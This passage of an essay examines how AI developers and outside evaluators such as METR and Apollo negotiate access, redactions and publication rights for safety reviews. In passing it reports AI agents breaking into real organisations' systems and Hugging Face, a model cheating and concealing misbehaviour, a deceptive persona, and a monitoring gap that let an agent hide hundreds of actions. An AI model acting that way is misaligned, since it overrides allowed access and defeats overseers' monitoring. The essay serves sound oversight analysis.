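Most arguments about access concern the developer's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have secrets as well, and that a test may be less trustworthy if the developer can watch it. They define the problem using sets. Let P_D be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E and R_D be the same for the evaluator's secrets and the developer's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

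P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need to know how the developer trained the model, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer may need to check that the evaluator isn't misusing a model that has no safeguards, and the obvious way is to read the evaluator's queries, which contain the secret test questions. Checklists and enclaves both reduce these conflicts by changing what each side needs. For example, an evaluator who only needs to know whether training penalised certain thoughts doesn't need the training code.

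Evaluators hide their questions mainly so that the developer can't train on them, but also because some questions about weapons are hazardous. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Developers may promise not to store an evaluator's queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the evaluator can check this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, were worried enough to test OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and keep their fully private questions off the company's servers.

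An evaluator may want to hide its methods too. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the car's speed. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model and runs the model itself, so it could supply a different version. An enclave doesn't rule this out, because the attestation identifies the software that ran but doesn't by itself prove that customers get the same model. The developer could give each version an arbitrary identification number without revealing anything about its design, but somebody would have to check that the developer assigned the numbers honestly.

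Developers have good reasons to see what evaluators do. After an early test by METR, then part of the organisation ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer can get most of the same benefit by telling the evaluator more about the model. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.6 Sol when it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its programming tool, for outside assessments. It could write the guide without knowing METR's tasks.

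Keeping a test secret from the developer is harder to justify when the test itself could cause damage. Since its models broke into real companies' systems during evaluations, Anthropic has required monitoring of the model's thinking and actions in outside cyber tests. If only the evaluator can see what the model is doing, the developer can't step in when the evaluator misses something. The two sides could approve a monitoring program that runs inside the enclave and stops the test if the model goes beyond its limits. The program wouldn't show the developer the questions. Neither trial tested such a program.

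### What an enclave can't supply

An enclave can answer only questions that somebody has already thought of. This would suit some questions about training history. For example, a program could search a developer's logs and count how many times a grader received the model's reasoning as well as its answer. But the logs have to exist, and the developer has to supply all of them. If one team kept its records elsewhere, the program would return a precise count that was too low, and the attestation would still be valid.

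The program also can't report what the developer's staff think. For the sabotage review, METR read an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. A critique like that may show which arguments the company's specialists found weak and what they would test if they had more time. An evaluator could ask a yes-or-no question about whether any employees disagreed with the risk report, but in most large companies somebody always does, so the evaluator would need to know why.

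Unexpected findings are the hardest to get this way. METR based its follow-up questions on statements in Anthropic's unredacted documents and checklist answers. An evaluator who had seen neither would have had little reason to write a program that looked for a deceptive persona in early versions of the model. The evaluator might eventually have found the persona by testing those versions, but only if it had known to ask for them.

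This will become a bigger problem if models learn to hide misbehaviour. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release could not settle whether they had, since the evaluator would need "deep access to internal systems".

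## Full reading with limits on what is published

A developer can also let an evaluator read unredacted material and protect its secrets by limiting what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator who reads whole documents can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. The public gets the evaluator's conclusions and as much of the evidence as the developer will release.

Readers of such a report have to trust that the evaluator judged the evidence well, and that the developer didn't cut anything that would have changed their minds. The evaluator can help with the second concern by describing the cuts. METR worked under several sets of terms in 2025 and 2026, which varied a good deal in how much they allowed it to tell readers.

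### The redactions in Anthropic's 2025 report

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic supplied both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR judged the cuts by four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
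- **Balance:** whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether anything Anthropic removed affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The criteria are separate because a redaction can meet some and fail others. For example, a single number may be a genuine trade secret and take up only half a line, yet be the main evidence for a conclusion.

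METR found the cuts relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred in the text. METR confirmed this, so readers could be fairly sure that the unmarked passages were complete.

Anthropic said it made redactions to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that every redaction fit one of these reasons, and that the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. It thought that publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm. Readers can't check this opinion, but METR did criticise the report on other points. Its published review lists three significant and nine minor issues. An earlier draft listed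 six significant and 17 minor issues, many of which Anthropic dealt with before publication.

The material cuts concerned how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic difference, partly because of its estimate of the increase in effective compute. A small increase would make a sudden jump in ability less likely, while a large one would be a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the older model. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise the missing evidence. Readers of the final public report learn that Anthropic gave METR the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4, but the report omits both.

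METR considered these omissions appropriate and said they were the only ones material to its assessment. It used the redacted information to conclude that the risk was also very low for Opus 4.1. Readers have to take METR's word for that conclusion, and METR had to take Anthropic's word for the compute estimate. Anthropic did share details of whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark matched a projection from early in its reinforcement learning. Such a comparison can reveal an unexpected jump in ability, but it can't confirm the compute estimate, so METR could have missed a mistake in Anthropic's calculation.

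A broad range, such as "less than tenfold", might have been a better compromise. Competitors would have learned little from it, and readers could have compared later models with it.

### METR's reviews in 2026

An evaluator and the public may also read different drafts. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It expected the public report to match the later version in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised a further review if any changes affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could quote a favourable review of a text it had since rewritten.

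Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, finds that Anthropic's report doesn't adequately support this conclusion. METR had seen non-public material for the review, so confidential access didn't prevent it from criticising the report in public.

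The next review, published on 20 October, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. It was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

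On 5 November METR published two documents after about eleven weeks of much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says it describes every redaction that mattered to this review's conclusions.

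Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence from the second document, which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could still publish its main conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. What used to be a year's progress would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four months at the high end. Governments and safety teams might respond differently to those two speeds, but outsiders can't use the missing evidence to narrow the range. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

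METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. For instance, if METR noted that Anthropic had removed "the effect of method X on training speed", competitors would learn that method X was worth trying.

Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff had some disagreements about it, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, in a passage that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

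Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of reliance in September. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject.

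The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect for the reason she gives. When an accountant says that a company's books meet an established standard, readers know roughly what the accountant checked. A judgement that "the risk is low" depends much more on who makes it. The choice of evaluator matters less for a factual finding, such as that a filter was off for eleven months, but it matters a lot for the November assessment. If METR's staff disagreed after seeing the evidence, a different group of experts might have reached another conclusion. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same material separately, which would test METR's judgement without publishing any secrets.

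Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second argument against publication is reasonable, but it is hard to separate from the commercial one, since Anthropic would also want to keep for itself any method that would help rivals speed up.

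### A Claude model as a reviewer

Anthropic also had one of its own models check the August report. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the report was.

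The model called the report mostly candid but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it.

Using a model is an easy way to look for excessive redaction. It can compare a long report with many internal documents, and because it runs on the developer's systems, no outsider has to hold copies of them. But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish its answer. Mythos 5 was also one of the models the report assessed. Its objection that an important incident is missing would be most useful to a human evaluator, who could ask to see the incident, whereas other readers know only that it was left out.

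### The terms of METR's reports

The table lists what the developer could do to each of METR's main reports from this period, and what METR told readers about it.

| METR's report | The developer's rights | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Publication review under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but couldn't block the report | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
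| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 (with Redwood Research) | OpenAI redacted non-public information | METR and Redwood had also changed the tone and emphasis after OpenAI's comments |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Anthropic used neither |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, October 2026 (with Redwood Research) | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | METR and Redwood couldn't disclose individual redactions |
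| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had done so, and whether findings depended on it |

The terms didn't improve steadily, partly because METR had agreed to some of them months before it published. The reviewers of the misalignment section, for example, began under an older arrangement and expected different terms in the future.

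OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defended this as a sensible way to prevent an accidental leak. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. OpenAI had also reviewed METR's GPT-5 report in 2025, and Sato gave much the same assurance about that report.

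METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI could have disregarded their informal understanding and relied on the contract to stop publication.

METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

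In return, METR let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies join such an exercise, and the one with the weakest monitoring drops out after reading its private report. The public report would then describe only the four companies with better monitoring, though every sentence in it could still be true. METR also let the companies remove some interesting supporting details without telling readers, because it considered those cuts too minor to mention.

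The test of OpenAI's agent monitoring had the strictest rule on disclosing cuts, because the evaluators couldn't tell readers that OpenAI had removed something. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI had a good security reason to keep details of the weaknesses private, at least until it had fixed them. (It says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.) But security doesn't explain the rule against disclosing cuts. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

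Giving evaluators the right to disclose redactions also makes unredacted reports more credible. Suppose developers make important cuts to one report in five. If evaluators can always say when this has happened, and do, readers can assume that a report without a notice is missing nothing important. Otherwise, readers have to allow for a 20% chance of an important cut in every report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

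After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the agents' behaviour, but only for 7 to 13 July and only on a fixed list of questions. Critics complained that the agents had been active before and after those dates, and that the questions left out how the behaviour had arisen and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also couldn't query the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

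METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back. But if they had missed the gaps, they would have published findings from incomplete records, and readers would have had no way of knowing.

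OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stand by their findings. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

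The limits on scope probably restricted what the public learned more than the redactions did. An evaluator who reads a document can at least say that the public version omits part of it. If the developer ruled out a question from the start, the evaluator may have no evidence on it to redact.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In a public letter the same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

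In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters that month. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it would keep the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it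 had made major redactions.

A third unnamed person told Reuters that such talks are difficult because the information evaluators need to judge risk is sometimes information that companies regard as important intellectual property. The compute estimate from 2025 is a small example, and the November assessment is a much larger one.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

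These terms are much better than the veto Anthropic had held over METR's review of the misalignment section, but evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need its approval to publish. Anthropic says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That may justify a check for accidental leaks, but a new evaluator is also in the weakest position to resist pressure over its conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

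The November assessment is a poor test of the October terms. McCandlish said that this work had begun earlier and was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the assessment, which sounds broader than "narrowly defined redactions".

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

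A separate rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety check often fails, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it may make staff less candid. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a claim that only three people could have made, OpenAI can probably work out who made it.

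### Whether secrecy also protects reputations

Developers say they redact reports to protect confidential information. Critics suspect developers also want to avoid embarrassment. The clearest proof would be a deleted passage that was embarrassing but had no commercial or security value. Outsiders don't see deleted passages, so they rely on indirect evidence.

Some of this evidence favours the developers, who have let evaluators publish unflattering findings. In the GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI approved, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It also wrote that the model concealed misbehaviour. If OpenAI's communications staff were trying to remove bad news, they missed a good deal of it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its unfavourable verdict in May, and in November it let METR report that the company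 might have crossed its own warning threshold in July. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. (Investors may have welcomed the news of faster progress, so the acceleration finding itself was not necessarily bad publicity.)

Anthropic has also disclosed a problem it found while preparing material for an evaluator. In July it had reported three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic told the people affected, searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic would have found it hard to hide the incident from METR by then, but it still published it.

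The best evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and acknowledging that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

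Anthropic's public wording accurately described its central estimate. In the private version, Anthropic also judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic could have published this uncertainty without revealing how it had achieved the acceleration, since it had already told competitors that the figure was below two. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. Anthropic may instead have wanted to sound reassuring or to keep the summary simple.

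Reputation can also influence a report before the developer redacts anything. METR says it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

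METR would probably have been right to leave out some of those claims regardless of what the companies thought. But readers might have found a comparison between the companies useful, and when an evaluator leaves one out, the developer has nothing to redact. Counting redactions therefore underestimates how much concern for a company's reputation affects a report.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure. But METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). A developer could withdraw either without explanation, and METR would struggle to do the same work without them.

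On this evidence, developers don't routinely suppress damaging conclusions, though a report that a developer blocked completely might never become known. Concern for reputation seems to have more influence on wording, the scope of an investigation and what evaluators choose to leave out. An evaluator can test a doubtful redaction by offering to remove the technical details and keep the finding. Suppose a developer has fixed a monitoring system that used to miss hundreds of an agent's actions. If the developer still objects to disclosing only that the old system missed them, it is probably not protecting its security.

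## Tiers of access and evaluators working inside the company

A developer that sends an evaluator confidential documents depends on the evaluator to protect the copies. When METR exposed a database by mistake in May 2026, the private material in it was at risk because it was on METR's systems. A developer can avoid this by having evaluators read the documents at its offices, on its computers. The evaluators then have no copies to lose, and the developer can log what they open and cancel their access the same day.

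Working on site also helps evaluators. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. If a log is confusing, the evaluator can ask the engineer who wrote the program that produced it, instead of sending a written question and waiting.

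Developers are unlikely to give this much access to an evaluator they don't know. They can instead start the evaluator on a narrow task and share more as they come to trust it, or when the task requires more access.

### Anthropic's three levels

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three levels of access, which NDTV describes:

| Level | What the evaluator does or sees | Who controls publication |
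|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Middle | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Highest | Access like an employee's | Much the same as at the middle level |

SecureBio is at the lowest level of access and METR at the highest. Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to Clubic, Anthropic and METR settled in advance which categories of information Anthropic can redact. If Anthropic cut a figure as a training secret, METR could object that the figure didn't fit the category, or that readers needed it to judge the conclusion. The objection wouldn't restore the figure, but it would pressure Anthropic to defend the cut.

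The evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to publish. This is odd, because an evaluator that sees fewer secrets can leak fewer, so Anthropic should have less reason to require approval of its reports. If new evaluators make mistakes because they are still learning how Anthropic's models work, Anthropic could correct those mistakes by commenting on a draft, without a veto.

The levels also combine trust with need, but an evaluator new to Anthropic may still need detailed records to answer a narrow question, such as whether a safety filter ran on every account. An evaluator that hopes to move up a level has some reason to be lenient. SecureBio, for instance, may get more access after its current review, though there is no sign that this has influenced it. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions for each level and moving up any evaluator that meets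 them, whatever its last report concluded.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

The six METR employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. By default, METR can therefore see any information that isn't in an excluded category, whereas most outside evaluators see only what the developer chooses to give them.

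An evaluator with access like a risk team's still can't see everything. Large developers restrict many secrets to the employees who need them, and a researcher who studies risk may never see the details of a new training method. If another team keeps a problem from Anthropic's risk staff, METR may miss it too. To guard against this, METR could ask which systems the risk teams can't open and request access to those that matter.

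Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the regulator can order it to change what it does. METR works inside Anthropic by agreement and can't order it to do anything. But US bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, while METR can publish its own.

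### What the three exclusions could hide

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from METR. Each exclusion could hide something important, although Anthropic could prevent most of the resulting harm without disclosing the information.

METR has mainly studied the risks of Anthropic's own use of its models, where customer data is often irrelevant. But misbehaviour in a customer's account can be evidence about the same model. If Claude hid an error from a customer who then complained, and the conversation counted as customer data, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's summary of it. Anthropic could ask the customer's permission to share the conversation, or remove identifying details first. A narrow definition of customer data would also help. For example, conversations with Anthropic's own contractors shouldn't count merely because they took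 place on the product customers use.

Excluding privileged material matters most when METR checks whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Lawyers may help decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, so some of the best evidence about the decision may be in their emails. The underlying facts aren't privileged, so Anthropic can give those to METR. It could also list the privileged documents it withholds, with their dates, authors and general subjects, as parties to US lawsuits normally do. If the list showed 40 emails about an incident that Anthropic had called trivial, METR would know to ask more questions.

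Of the excluded information, architecture details are the most likely to affect METR's conclusions, because clean reasoning traces are much weaker evidence if a model can do long reasoning without writing it down. The exclusion may be less strict in practice, since Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture details when the stakes justify it, and METR had relevant information about each company's architecture for its early 2026 assessment.

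However, METR has to know when to ask. If Anthropic changed the design in a way that allowed much more hidden reasoning, and METR kept relying on the old information, METR could misread every trace it saw. Anthropic could promise to tell METR whenever the upper limit on hidden computation rises.

METR says its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations, according to NDTV. Readers will learn about the gaps METR knows of, but METR can't tell them whether a document it never saw would have changed its conclusions.

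### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce (a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). The table uses the terms that thezvi quotes.

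| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run |
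| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting safety documents | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Access for its own researchers and software to analyse models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

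Apollo's project is the most ambitious. It will assess four claims: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests don't provoke it, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. These claims depend on one another. For example, OpenAI's records showing no attempts would be reassuring only if its monitors would have caught them. Apollo can judge how far to trust those records because it can also test the monitors, which an evaluator who received only the records couldn't do.

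METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. That freedom is useful, and the largest run is a sensible place to start. But OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. A problem that arose in a smaller run would fall outside the assessment. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

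ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff. But assessors can't read OpenAI's staff Slack messages, according to thezvi. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to.

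The choice of employees matters even if OpenAI makes it honestly. Suppose 40 engineers know a monitoring system well and five of them have serious doubts about it. If OpenAI picks four of them at random for interviews, there is a 57% chance that it picks none of the five with doubts. An evaluator who could read the team's internal discussions would probably notice the doubts and ask to speak to the people who raised them. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR could at least contact volunteers and other employees privately.

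As thezvi points out, none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic lists such checks among the main jobs of embedded evaluators. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, using the Hugging Face break-in as its example. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo's work on internal use may overlap with that analysis, but it doesn't investigate those incidents.

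Under these terms, OpenAI hasn't yet met Altman's pledge. But the agreements offer much more than a week with a finished model, because outsiders will be able to examine training while it can still be changed. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and expects more embedded work. It also plans a follow-up of about eight weeks with Transluce in early 2027, including access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

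### Observers and exclusive evaluators

Reuters reports that the measures under discussion to stop embedded evaluators from taking secrets to rivals include having employees watch them work and barring them from working at another developer at the same time.

OpenAI used strict physical controls when METR and Redwood tested its agent monitoring that summer. According to Reuters, the two researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They still found several new weaknesses in three weeks, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. Evaluators can therefore do useful work under strict supervision, at least when the job is a technical search for flaws.

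Supervision probably does more damage to interviews. An engineer who thinks her manager skipped a safety check is unlikely to say so in front of another employee, especially one who reports to the same manager. The employee observing the interviews also learns which problems the evaluator suspects. If the evaluator asks three people about the same deleted file, the company can prepare an explanation before the fourth interview.

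Observers are also expensive. If Anthropic assigned one employee to every two of METR's six evaluators, it would need three people full time. They might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what was on it. A developer could get most of the benefit by logging what evaluators open, and use observers only for its most valuable material, such as training code. It should let evaluators hold interviews in private.

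The effect of a ban on working for two developers depends on whether it applies to individuals or to organisations. A ban that applies only to individuals is fairly easy to accept, because METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and it already separates its Anthropic team from colleagues on other projects. If the ban applied to organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and the one it didn't choose might struggle to find a replacement with similar experience.

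Restricting an evaluator to one developer would also make it more dependent on that developer. It could lose all its embedded work after an unwelcome report, whereas an evaluator that works with four developers can lose one and carry on.

Both kinds of ban make it harder to compare companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows why comparison is useful. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index combining scores from many tests, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4.

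METR suggested that the gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. An evaluator with inside access to several developers could ask each how it prepares models for these tests. If separate teams had to do this work, they could agree on the questions beforehand and compare only short answers that each company had cleared.

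### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can learn little from employees who are afraid to talk to them. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of the three have linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

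These accounts are compatible, since a researcher could have passed on something he had no right to share while trying to help an evaluator. A company has to be able to dismiss employees for serious breaches, even well-meant ones. But the rules may have been unclear, or OpenAI may have enforced them more strictly because the information was unwelcome. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without more details from OpenAI.

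All three later objected to the November agreements, which they regard as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know its internal practices better than most critics.

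The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly with evaluators, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the people involved. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer whether a monitoring system has ever failed. The engineer remembers a failure that isn't in the documents the evaluator has received. He knows that the company recently dismissed three people over sensitive information, but not what they did. The engineer's safest choice is to refer the evaluator to a manager, and the evaluator may never hear about the failure.

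Clear rules about what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides. Anthropic told its employees to treat METR's staff like colleagues, with a few excluded categories, so an engineer can answer most questions without asking anyone. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more restrictive, because OpenAI selects the employees and Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish what they say. OpenAI could still tell those employees in writing which subjects are off limits, name somebody who can settle doubtful cases within a day, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. If that person forbids an answer, the evaluator should be able to report that the question went unanswered.

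### The cost in staff time

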